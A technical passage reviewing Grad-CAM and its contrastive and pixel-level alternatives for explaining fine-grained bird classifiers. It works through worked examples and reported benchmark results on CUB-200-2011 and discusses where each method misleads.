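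Grad-CAM sometimes returns a blank heatmap, and researchers don't always count these cases when they evaluate it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which tests attribution methods on questions about computer-drawn scenes, reports that some Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere and excludes those cases from the analysis. Its average scores for Grad-CAM therefore cover only the cases where the method produced a nonzero map.

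No one appears to have published a count of blank or flat Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs. The closest evidence is in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025). They fine-tuned VGG-16 on CUB-200-2011 and drew Grad-CAM maps without the ReLU for the two most likely species in each photograph. They chose the photographs at random from those where the second species had a probability above 10%. In every picture they show, the negative area is much larger than the positive one.

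The ReLU would leave most of each of those maps empty, but none completely blank, since each has some positive area. A small positive area isn't necessarily an error. The paper that Eriksson and colleagues were replicating had instead reported larger positive areas than negative ones, and they suspect that the two groups drew their maps differently. Their network had fully connected layers, so their result is weak evidence about ResNet-50. Checking the maps of the top two species for all 5,794 test images, on both kinds of network, would take little computation and would show how common blank maps are.

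### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. A 224 × 224 picture then gives a 14 × 14 grid of tokens. Many models add a summary token, usually written CLS, and compute the logits from it alone. Eriksson and colleagues apply Grad-CAM by treating the patch tokens from a late layer as if they were the cells of a convolutional grid.

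The choice of layer can cause a blank heatmap. If the logits depend only on the summary token, the final layer's output patch tokens have no effect on the logits, so the gradients for those patch tokens are exactly zero, and so is the heatmap. The program has to use patch tokens from before the last attention step, because those can still affect the summary token.

The heat may also be in the wrong place. In a convolutional network, a cell's information comes mostly from nearby pixels. In a transformer, attention lets any token take in information from any other, so the token at the beak's position may no longer represent the beak.

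Some tokens stop describing their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examines tokens with unusually large values in DINOv2, a large model trained without labels. A classifier given a single random large-valued token from each picture was much more accurate than one given a random ordinary token, so the large-valued tokens contained information about the whole picture. They had also lost detail about their own patch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and notes that they appear in areas with little information, such as plain background. If such a token over empty sky contained the evidence for a Blue Grosbeak, Grad-CAM would put the heat on the sky. A reader would conclude that the network used the background, when the evidence had come from the bird.

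According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), the original claim about these tokens concerns models with more than 300 million parameters, and the model Eriksson and colleagues used has about 86 million. But smaller models may still have problems. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) compares each patch token with the summary token and finds that, under several kinds of training, background patches resemble the summary more than they should. The best-matching patch also fell on the object much less often than in convolutional networks. The paper attributes this to training with whole-image labels, which don't require a model to keep evidence about the bird in the bird's own patches. These experiments measured the tokens and not Grad-CAM heatmaps, so how much the tokens mislead Grad-CAM on birds has not been tested.

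The usual remedy is to add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere else to store information about the whole picture. They reduce the number of large-valued tokens, but *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* finds that large values are not the root cause of the misplaced evidence. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that once registers are added, the summary token may draw on them instead of the patches. A heatmap on the patch grid can't show evidence that reaches the logit through a register, because registers have no position in the picture.

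## Heatmaps that compare the predicted class with similar classes

Grad-CAM works backwards from the logit of one class, and for similar species that logit comes mostly from evidence they share. Several methods keep most of Grad-CAM's calculation but start it from a comparison between classes. The resulting contrastive heatmap explains why one class scored above another, which is called the reference class.

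The simplest comparison subtracts one logit from another. On a network with a pooled linear head, the map before the ReLU is then, apart from a constant factor,

$$M_A(p) - M_B(p) = (w_A - w_B)^{\top} A(p).$$

In the blue-bird example, species A has weights of 5 for blue plumage and 1 for the wing bar, and species B has 5 and −1. The difference is 0 on the body and 2 at the wing bar, so the finished heatmap has one red cell. A second network that does not use the wing bar has weights of 5 and 0 for both species, so the difference is 0 everywhere. The ordinary heatmaps of the two networks looked almost the same, but the comparison shows that only the first network uses the wing bar to distinguish the species.

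The average of the difference map is the gap between the two logits, apart from the biases, but normalisation hides the size of that gap. If training noise had left the second network with plumage weights of 5.01 and 5, the difference would be only 0.01 on the body, yet normalisation would turn the whole bird red. Printing the logit gap beside a contrastive heatmap is therefore even more important than printing the logit beside an ordinary one.

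An early version comes from Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*. They start the backward pass from the loss that the network would have if the reference class $d$ were the correct label. The gradient of that loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log P_d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_s P_s\,\frac{\partial S_s}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

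If the network is almost certain of class $c$, the sum is nearly the gradient of $S_c$, so the whole expression is nearly the gradient of $S_c - S_d$. For a photograph of a spoonbill, the ordinary Grad-CAM map covers the body, while the comparison with a flamingo highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. Prabhushankar and colleagues support the method with examples like this one, and later work measured whether such maps are any better.

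### Weighted contrast

Wang and Wang (2022), in *"Why Not Other Classes?"*, compare the target class with all its rivals at once. Eriksson and colleagues, who reproduced the work, give the formula for this weighted contrast. For a target class $t$ it amounts to

$$C_t(p) = M_t(p) - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s M_s(p), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1 - P_t}.$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1. A rival with 80% of the probability that the target leaves over gets a weight of 0.8.

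Grad-CAM produces the same map if it starts from the softmax probability instead of the logit and skips the ReLU. Raising the target's own logit changes its probability at the rate $P_t(1-P_t)$, and raising a rival's logit changes it at the rate $-P_t P_s$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P_t(1-P_t)\left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

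The remaining steps of Grad-CAM are averages and weighted sums, so the bracket turns into $C_t$, apart from a constant. The factor in front of the bracket nearly vanishes when the network is confident. Starting from $S_t - \log\sum_{s\neq t} e^{S_s}$ avoids this factor, because its gradient is the bracket alone.

Suppose species B has four-fifths of the remaining probability and the brown sparrow has one-fifth, with weights of 0 on the body and 1 at the wing bar. The map for A is then 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 on the body and 6 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 at the wing bar. The faint colour on the body is correct because blue plumage separates A from the sparrow.

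Eriksson and colleagues tested the method with the VGG-16 they had fine-tuned on CUB-200-2011, again using only photographs whose second-ranked species had a probability above 10%. They drew a map for each of the top two species, kept either the map's positive or its negative regions, and blurred the rest of the photograph. They had both methods alter the same number of pixels. The table shows each species' relative probability, which is its share of the combined probability of the top two.

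| | Whole photograph | Positive regions, Grad-CAM | Positive regions, weighted contrast | Negative regions, Grad-CAM | Negative regions, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second species | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With only Grad-CAM's positive regions visible, the second species' average share was 0.461, still below its rival's. With the positive regions from weighted contrast, it was 0.759, well above its rival's. Grad-CAM's negative regions should have lowered the second species' share, but they raised it from 0.288 to 0.402. Blurring most of a photograph probably moves both species' shares towards a half. If so, Grad-CAM's positive and negative regions for the second species had nearly the same effect. Filling the removed areas with zeros or the average colour instead of blurring them gave similar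 numbers.

In a separate experiment on nine ImageNet networks, changing the pixels along the gradient of a single logit raised that logit, while following the gradient of the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. This is consistent with the idea of shared evidence, since a change that raises one class's logit can also raise those of competing classes.

Weighted contrast did best in both tests, which Eriksson and colleagues regard as very much expected, because the tests score a method by the class probability and weighted contrast follows the gradient of that probability. The blurring test is still informative because it shows that the gradient, which describes only tiny changes, remains a useful guide when most of the photograph is blurred.

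The advantage shrinks when the network gives one species a very high probability. In photographs whose second species had a probability below 10%, the most likely species started with a share of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with Grad-CAM and 0.979 with weighted contrast. Keeping the negative regions still produced different shares, 0.442 and 0.351. A share of 0.985 leaves almost no room for improvement, but Eriksson and colleagues also saw no visible difference between the two kinds of map in these photographs. They suggest that the other classes then have similar, very small probabilities, so their maps partly cancel when summed. They also found that explanations are stronger for classes with high logits, and expect a dominant class to outweigh the others by a factor of three or four.

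When no other species stands out, weighted contrast compares the bird with a blend of many species, and blue plumage separates a Blue Grosbeak from most of them. Someone who wants to know why the network didn't predict a particular species should subtract only that species.

Eriksson and colleagues also tried always subtracting the strongest competing class, which gave the top two species exactly opposite maps. Subtracting a plain average over all other classes hardly changed the Grad-CAM map. Weighted contrast, which subtracts a blend of the other classes, is more useful when several species are plausible. In one photograph with three likely species, it highlighted a few spots in the background for the most likely one, which suggests that the network was not using the bird alone.

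### Finer-CAM

*Finer-CAM* subtracts only part of the reference class. Zhang and colleagues start the backward pass from $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $\gamma$ is the comparison strength, and Grad-CAM's channel weights become

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the method is ordinary Grad-CAM. The default is $\gamma = 0.6$, and the method averages the weights over the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. It needs only the logit of the reference species, not a photograph of it.

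Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's after the ReLU gives noisy results, as Zhang and colleagues show, because the ReLU has already set negative values to 0. If the map for A is −1 at some position before the ReLU and the map for B is −3, the position favours A by 2, but both finished heatmaps show 0 there.

Splitting the weights into an average $u$ of the two species and a remainder for each shows what a partial subtraction leaves behind:

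$$w_c - \gamma w_d = (1-\gamma)\,u + r_c - \gamma\,r_d.$$

At a strength of 0.6, 40% of the shared part stays in the map. Species A then gets 2 on the body and 3.6 at the wing bar, so the body still has 0.56 of the maximum after normalisation. The leftover colour outlines the bird, which helps a viewer place the wing bar, but the viewer could mistake it for evidence against B.

The bird whose yellow neck and chest Grad-CAM highlighted is an Andean Siskin. In the maps of Zhang and colleagues, the heat moves to the wing when the bird is compared with a Patagonian Sierra Finch, to the head when it is compared with a Canary, and to the back when it is compared with a Bananaquit.

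To measure the improvement, they propose the relative drop. They mask the hottest pixels and record the confidence in the target class $c$ and in the most similar class $d$ before and after (marked with a star):

$$RD = (p^c - p^c_{\star}) - (p^d - p^d_{\star}).$$

If masking lowers the model's confidence in the target class from 0.60 to 0.40 and raises its confidence in the rival class from 0.30 to 0.35, the relative drop is 0.25. Masking evidence that the classes share lowers both confidences, so the relative drop is smaller. The table gives results for CUB-200-2011 with 5% of the pixels masked, along with the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) and the share of the heat that falls inside the box around the bird.

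| Method | Relative drop | Deletion | Heat inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.582 |
| Grad-CAM with comparison | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.629 |
| LayerCAM | 0.106 | 0.023 | 0.625 |
| LayerCAM with comparison | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| Score-CAM | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.670 |
| Score-CAM with comparison | 0.098 | 0.029 | 0.683 |

The comparison raised the relative drop for all three methods, but by no more than 0.011. The measure also favours Finer-CAM, because Finer-CAM is designed to highlight places that raise one logit relative to another, and removing such places increases the relative drop. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second most likely class as the reference optimises the measure directly.

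Much of the gain depends on which class is used as the reference. On Birds-525, Grad-CAM alone had a relative drop of 0.174. Comparing with the second most likely species raised it to 0.198, the third gave 0.178, and the fourth gave 0.174, the same as no comparison. Averaging over several references gave 0.192. The relative drop measures the target against its most similar class, so a map that correctly found the difference from the fourth species would still score low, and a low score there doesn't mean the comparison failed.

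The deletion score for Grad-CAM stayed at 0.024. Zhang and colleagues argue that the full deletion curve is a poor test for a heatmap of small details, which is reasonable, since most of the curve is measured long after those details have been removed. The score was also already so low that the network's confidence must have collapsed almost at once, whichever map guided the masking.

The proportion of heat inside the box rose from 58% to 63%, perhaps because the subtraction removes background evidence that similar species share. Like the other box tests, this one doesn't show whether the heat fell on the right part of the bird.

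A larger reservation is that Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on the CLIP classifier, a vision transformer whose 58.4% accuracy on CUB-200-2011 is some 30 percentage points below that of a good ResNet-50 method. A network that often confuses two species may not have learned what separates them. In their failure cases, which fit this concern, Grad-CAM highlighted large areas away from the animal, often when the classifier was wrong, and the comparison didn't help. The comparison also doesn't help when the target differs greatly from every other class.

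They repeated the tests with DINOv2, which reached 66.4%. The comparison raised Grad-CAM's relative drop on CUB-200-2011 from 0.124 to 0.151. LayerCAM had 0.174 without the comparison and 0.192 with it, so switching to LayerCAM helped more than adding the comparison to Grad-CAM. The comparison lowered the relative drop in one case, from 0.042 to 0.036 for Score-CAM on Birds-525.

Both backbones are transformers, where heat on a patch may reflect evidence from another part of the image. Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and weighted contrast to a vision transformer trained on food photographs, and most of the maps seemed unrelated to the picture. Comparing classes can't correct a map when the evidence is in the wrong token. Finer-CAM's results would be more convincing on a ResNet-50 with high accuracy, where at least the location of the heat is roughly right.

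### Removing the shared direction

Finer-CAM has a strength that someone must choose. CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, computes one from the gradients. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on a held-out set of pictures and averages their gradients into $\bar{g}$. It then removes from the target's gradient $g_u$ the part that points in the same direction:

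$$g_u^{\perp} = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot \bar{g}}{\lVert \bar{g} \rVert^2}\,\bar{g}.$$

CASE then multiplies the rest with the feature maps and applies a ReLU as usual. On a pooled linear head, the gradients are proportional to the class weights, so CASE equals Finer-CAM with the fraction in the formula as its strength. For species A with B as the only reference, the strength is 24/26, or 0.92. The map's value is 0.38 on the body and 2.31 at the wing bar, which is a much clearer result than Finer-CAM gives at a strength of 0.6.

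The automatic strength can also be wrong. With weights of (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B, the two vectors are perpendicular, so CASE subtracts nothing. The map keeps a value of 1 on the whole body, although the plumage counts equally for both species. The weight vectors of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala had a cosine of 0.42. If the two vectors are about equally long, CASE would subtract only 42% of the Grandala's weights, less than Finer-CAM does. Like the cosine, the calculation also includes channels that are inactive in the photograph.

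CASE passed the overlap test on all four ImageNet networks (p < 0.0001), while Grad-CAM failed on three of them. Part of this success follows from how CASE computes its maps. In the blue-bird example, the map for B with A as the reference has values of 0.38 on the body and −1.54 at the wing bar. The ReLU removes the negative value, and normalisation turns the 11 remaining body cells bright red. The map for A peaks at the wing bar and the map for B peaks everywhere else on the bird, so their peaks don't overlap. But the map for B highlights only plumage that A also has, so low overlap doesn't show that a map highlights evidence specific to its class.

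CASE had no clear advantage when Williamson and colleagues masked the hottest 5% of pixels and measured the fall in confidence. On ResNet-50 the fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, and the two methods did not differ significantly on any of the networks. CASE did beat LayerCAM on ConvNeXt-Large, but LayerCAM and Score-CAM beat it on VGG-19. (The text also counts Grad-CAM++ among the winners on VGG-19, but the reported averages, 0.102 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.132 for CASE, point the other way.)

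Leaving out shared evidence makes the fall in confidence smaller, so these results are only weak evidence against CASE. The relative drop would have been a fairer test, though biased towards CASE. Changing the number of confused classes from one to ten made little difference to either result.

### A second head with independent scores

Oh and Noh make heatmaps without comparing classes. They add a second classifier head of the same design to a trained network and train only the new head. The original head still predicts the species, while the new one makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each species. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts each score $z$ into a probability independently of the other scores. Oh and Noh compute the heatmap from the new head, setting negative channel weights to zero.

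The new head is meant to remove an ambiguity in softmax, whose outputs stay the same when the same vector is added to every class's weights. In the new head, this addition would change the outputs and raise the training loss, so training determines the weights themselves and not only the differences between them.

This does not remove shared evidence. For 200 species, the training loss multiplies the error on the correct species by 199/200 and the error on each other species by 1/200. If every species has the same number of photographs, a wrong "yes" for species A on photographs of B counts 1/199 as much as a wrong "no" on photographs of A. One similar species therefore does little to lower the new head's weight on blue plumage. The heatmap also explains a head that did not make the prediction, as with CAM's rebuilt networks.

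Oh and Noh report large improvements in average drop. This is the test that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used for Grad-CAM++, in which the network runs again on the photograph multiplied by its heatmap. If the confidence in the predicted class is $P_i$ before and $P_i'$ after, the average drop over $N$ photographs is

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(P_i - P_i',\,0)}{P_i}.$$

Lower is better. The results for CUB-200-2011 depend strongly on the network:

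| Network and method | Original head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.38% | 19.07% |
| ResNet-50, LayerCAM | 43.69% | 19.07% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.88% | 35.66% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ | 31.11% | 33.98% |
| VGG-16, LayerCAM | 37.19% | 41.58% |

Most of the fall in average drop to 19.07% must come from the second head's new weights rather than from its use of only positive weights. On a pooled linear head, LayerCAM is Grad-CAM without the negative weights, and for ResNet-50 with the original head, its average drop was only 2.7 percentage points lower than Grad-CAM's.

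A lower average drop is not necessarily better for birds, because wide maps score well on this measure. Oh and Noh say that in their ImageNet examples the second head spreads the heat over the whole object instead of only its most distinctive part. If it does the same on birds, the average drop improves but the wing bar becomes harder to find. They also measured the share of photographs in which the network became more confident after the multiplication. For Grad-CAM, this share barely changed on ResNet-50, from 13.07% to 13.22%, but rose from 11.36% to 22.06% on VGG-16.

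The paper describes the gains as free of trade-offs, but two of the VGG-16 results in the table got worse. On Stanford Cars, the average drop for CAM on VGG-16 rose from 31.45% to 43.58%, although Grad-CAM's fell from 56.10% to 9.96%. The second head corrects an arbitrary offset, not the problem of heatmaps that look the same for two species, and the evidence doesn't show that it makes those heatmaps differ.

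### Which repairs cancel a common offset

Adding the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class adds $v^{\top}A(p)$ to every map. A comparison cancels this term if it subtracts as much as it adds. Weighted contrast cancels it because the $\alpha_s$ add up to 1. The method of Prabhushankar and colleagues also cancels it, because the probabilities in its sum add up to 1 and it subtracts the reference class once. Finer-CAM leaves $(1-\gamma)\,v^{\top}A(p)$ in the map, so it cancels the term only when $\gamma = 1$. Averaging over three references does not change this.

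CASE has no fixed coefficients, and its behaviour is harder to predict. The table shows species A's map before the ReLU, with B as the only rival, when every species' blue-plumage weight changes by the same amount. The first number in each cell is for the body and the second is for the wing bar.

| Change to every plumage weight | Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast | Finer-CAM at 0.6 | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
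| None | 5, 6 | 0, 2 | 2, 3.6 | 0.38, 2.31 |
| +5 | 10, 11 | 0, 2 | 4, 5.6 | 0.20, 2.18 |
| −5 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1.6 | 0, 0 |
| −10 | −5, −4 | 0, 2 | −2, −0.4 | −0.38, 1.54 |

At −5, the weights for A and B become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in exactly opposite directions. CASE removes everything along that line, including the wing bar that separates the species. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none that the subtraction had left almost empty, so this case seems rare in trained networks. Finer-CAM produces a blank map at −10, where the remaining offset outweighs the wing bar.

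The offset is probably small in most classifiers, so the part that Finer-CAM leaves in should do little harm. The better reason to raise the strength to 1 is to remove the shared evidence that also remains. Zhang and colleagues found that the relative drop peaked at a strength of 0.8 and fell slightly above that. They chose 0.6 after also considering the ordinary drop in confidence, which improves when the heatmap keeps some shared evidence. A strength of 1 suits someone who wants to know exactly where the gap between two logits comes from, while a lower strength may give a heatmap that is easier to look at.

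### Comparing with other photographs

The methods so far take the reference class from the classifier's logits. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), take it from photographs instead. They average each feature map of the target photograph into a vector $z$ and do the same for a group of reference photographs, whose mean vector is $\hat{\mu}$. The channel weights are

$$w^{*} = (S_v + \lambda I)^{-1}(z - \hat{\mu}),$$

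where $S_v$ records how the reference photographs vary among themselves and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Roughly speaking, a channel gets a large weight if the target photograph differs from the references on it and the references agree with one another.

DiffCAM's formula doesn't use the class weights, so an offset in them has no effect. The map may therefore also highlight a difference that the classifier ignores. If the target bird is flying and most of the reference birds are perched, the map could highlight the spread wings even if the network gives them no weight in choosing the species. DiffCAM shows how one photograph differs from others in the network's features, which is close to the reason for a prediction but not the same.

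When the reference is a single species, a small dataset could also make the heatmap sensitive to $\lambda$, a constant included for numerical convenience. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels at its last layer. Thirty photographs can vary in at most 29 independent directions. In all other directions, $S_v$ is zero and the weights depend entirely on $\lambda$.

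Li and colleagues tested DiffCAM on CUB-200-2011 with a ResNet-50, using the dataset's body-part annotations to define where two species differ. With a similar species as the reference, DiffCAM had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.17. GALORE, which combines several attribution maps with the classifier's confidence, had 0.60 and 0.16, so both methods missed most of the parts that differ. The overlap with the correct parts was 0.20 for DiffCAM and 0.15 for GALORE. With a randomly chosen species as the reference, DiffCAM's precision rose to 0.83, which suggests that the task is much harder when the species are similar.

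Counterfactual methods identify what would have to change in an image for the network to choose the other species. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal et al., 2019) takes a second photograph, from the other class, and searches it for regions that change the prediction when they replace regions of the first. When Li and colleagues tested this approach on similar species, it had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.12. *SCOUT*, another early method, uses attribution maps to isolate the critical regions, which avoids searching through every possible replacement.

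*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* applies the replacement idea to misclassified birds, such as a Laysan albatross misclassified as a frigatebird. The program weakens the features at and around each grid position and records how much the prediction falls. It then replaces the features at the most important position with features from one of 20 correctly classified photographs, choosing a replacement that resembles the original and raises the probability of the correct species. It repeats this up to 100 times, until the prediction changes. One heatmap marks the features that supported the wrong species, and another marks those that brought about the correction.

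Such a replacement tests the network directly, whereas a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change. However, the patched grid of features may not correspond to any possible photograph, and a different set of 20 photographs could lead to different replacements. There may also be other ways to change the network's prediction.

### Choosing the reference class

The heatmap depends on which class the prediction is compared with. Prabhushankar and colleagues drew maps comparing a photograph of a bull mastiff with each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Most of the maps were the same, because the dog's face distinguishes it from both a golf ball and a minibus. The map changed only for similar classes. For the boxer, another breed of dog, the heat moved to the snout.

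Methods differ in how they choose the reference classes. Weighted contrast uses the network's probabilities for the photograph being explained, so a species with a very low probability has almost no influence. Zhang and colleagues also used the runners-up when they analysed single references. CASE uses the network's past mistakes, so every photograph of a species gets the same reference classes. On CUB-200-2011, this choice would rest on very little evidence, because the test set has about 29 photographs per species and a network with 88.7% accuracy gets about three of them wrong. Each of the three most commonly confused species could be chosen because of a single photograph. Williamson and colleagues themselves warn that confusion between classes may be unstable when data are scarce.

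The runners-up are a better default for birds, because they reflect what is visible in the photograph. If the tail is folded, the top runner-up may be a species that only the tail pattern would have ruled out. But the runners-up aren't always the species people want to compare. A birdwatcher who thought the bird was a Grandala wants the comparison with the Grandala, even if the network ranked it tenth, and a researcher studying a mistake wants the comparison with the correct species, which may also be ranked low.

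A user who can choose among 199 reference classes and adjust the strength can keep trying until the heatmap highlights the mark given in the field guide. The result would look like proof that the network uses that mark. Naming the reference class and the strength before drawing any maps removes most of this freedom. Showing the maps for several close species also makes it harder to present a lucky one as typical.

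## Comparison with gradient-based pixel attribution

Contrastive heatmaps deal with evidence shared between classes, but most keep Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM stops backpropagation at the last convolutional layer. Continuing it to the input image gives each pixel its own value, even within a beak smaller than a grid cell.

### From the logit to the pixels

The simplest pixel map is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the picture $x$:

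$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}.$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each input pixel in a single backward pass. Programs often display only the gradient's absolute value.

A pixel-gradient map of a bird photograph is usually a scatter of dots, denser on the bird than around it. Much of the scatter comes from the same ReLU switching that makes Grad-CAM's weights noisy in earlier layers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) also shows why edges stand out, using a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearest ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same everywhere inside an even patch of sky or plumage, so the gradient changes only at edges. The map of an untrained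 network can therefore show the outline of a wing.

SmoothGrad reduces noise in gradient maps by averaging the maps of many copies of an image, each with different random noise added to its pixels. With 50 copies, it needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a ReLU network without bias terms, these products add up to the logit, so the map divides the logit among the pixels. Because the image is one of the two factors, the map tends to look like a speckled copy of it.

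All three methods can miss evidence whose effect on the score has levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ to the photograph:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,dt.$$

The function from the RSI-Grad-CAM example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$, has a gradient of 0 at $x = 2$. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so integrated gradients gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. In general, the attributions for all the pixels add up to the difference between the logits of the photograph and the baseline. Programs approximate the integral in steps, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass.

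The baseline is meant to represent the absence of evidence, and people typically set it to zero. The choice affects the map because a pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of exactly 0, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, a black wing bar gets no attribution. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this problem on handwritten digits, using two networks that give the same outputs, though one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. A baseline of zero is black for the first network and white for the second, and integrated gradients produced different maps for them. When the baseline was black for both, the maps agreed.

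If the baseline is a photograph of species B, the attribution values account for the difference in species A's logit between the two photographs. They don't show why the network preferred A to B in the photograph being explained, so the map is not contrastive. Pixel-by-pixel subtraction also makes sense only if the two birds are in the same pose.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the values in each layer according to their contributions, much as FG-CAM does, and continues back to the pixels. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass with its own rules. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of LRP equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without bias terms. Other versions give more weight to positive contributions, which makes the map cleaner.

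Guided backpropagation makes a single change to the ordinary backward pass. Each ReLU blocks negative gradients as well as those it would normally block.

| Method | Forward and backward passes | Usual look on a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | Scattered dots, denser on the bird |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 and 50 | A softer cloud of dots |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | A speckled copy of the bird |
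| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 and 50 | A speckled copy with less noise |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 and 1 | A crisp sketch of edges and feathers |
| LRP | 1 and 1, with special rules | Outlines and facial features |
| Grad-CAM | 1 and part of 1 | A smooth blob |

Guided backpropagation produces the most attractive pictures in this group, and it is also the method whose pictures depend least on the class.

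### Why guided backpropagation gives the same picture for any class

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) drew maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. On a trained VGG-16, the two plain gradient maps differed much more on average than the two guided backpropagation maps. Nie et al. also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the guided map.

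One explanation of guided backpropagation's output starts with a small convolutional network with random weights. A filter passes the gradient back to a patch of the image only if it responded to that patch, and the average of many random filters that respond to a patch looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation also removes the negative coefficients, so the filters can't cancel one another, and their sum is approximately the original photograph, whichever class the user picks. About a thousand 3 × 3 filters are enough for a close match on a colour image. With the plain gradient, the positive and negative coefficients cancel and leave noise.

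Training VGG-16 makes its convolutional layers filter out much of the background, but the maps of the individual units in the first fully connected layer are still nearly identical. The guided map for a class sums these maps with non-negative coefficients, so it looks like any one of them. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected ones, the guided map stayed almost the same.

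A version of the blue-bird example shows what is lost. Suppose one hidden unit's map has the value 10 on the body and 11 at the wing bar, and another's has 10 on the body and 9 at the wing bar. Species A has weights of 1 and −1 on these units, and species B has −1 and 1.

| | Body | Wing bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation, species A | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary backpropagation, species B | 0 | −2 |
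| Guided backpropagation, species A | 10 | 11 |
| Guided backpropagation, species B | 10 | 9 |

The negative weights isolated the wing bar by subtracting the rest of the bird. Blocking these weights makes the picture cleaner but leaves the whole bird in both maps.

LRP can have the same problem. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) describes LRP maps for VGG-16 as specific to the photograph but independent of the class. Rules that favour positive contributions are a likely reason, since they also prevent cancellation.

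### Guided Grad-CAM and its user study

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Guided Grad-CAM to get both pixel detail and class sensitivity. It multiplies the upsampled Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" reports a test in which 43 paid workers saw maps for PASCAL VOC photographs that contained objects of exactly two categories. Each map was for one category, and workers had to say which. The test used VGG-16 and AlexNet and covered 90 combinations of image and category, with nine answers for each. Workers picked the right category in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Deconvolution, an older method that blocks negative gradients but ignores whether the ReLU was on, scored 53.33% alone and 61.23% when multiplied by Grad-CAM.

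Guided backpropagation did not help workers, who scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, though with only 90 combinations the gap below chance could easily be luck. Guided Grad-CAM was clearly better, but workers still got almost four in ten answers wrong on what should be an easy task. Selvaraju and colleagues did not include plain Grad-CAM in this study, so it is unclear from the result whether the pixel detail helped. In their masking test, Guided Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.261 with the true effects, barely above the 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone.

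The task also favors methods that locate objects, because the two objects are in different places. When the maps are computed for two species names on the same bird, the guided backpropagation maps are almost certainly nearly the same and the Grad-CAM maps may be too, in which case their products will also be nearly the same. Multiplying the maps adds no information about which stripes or feathers mattered, even though the visible detail looks like an explanation of the species.

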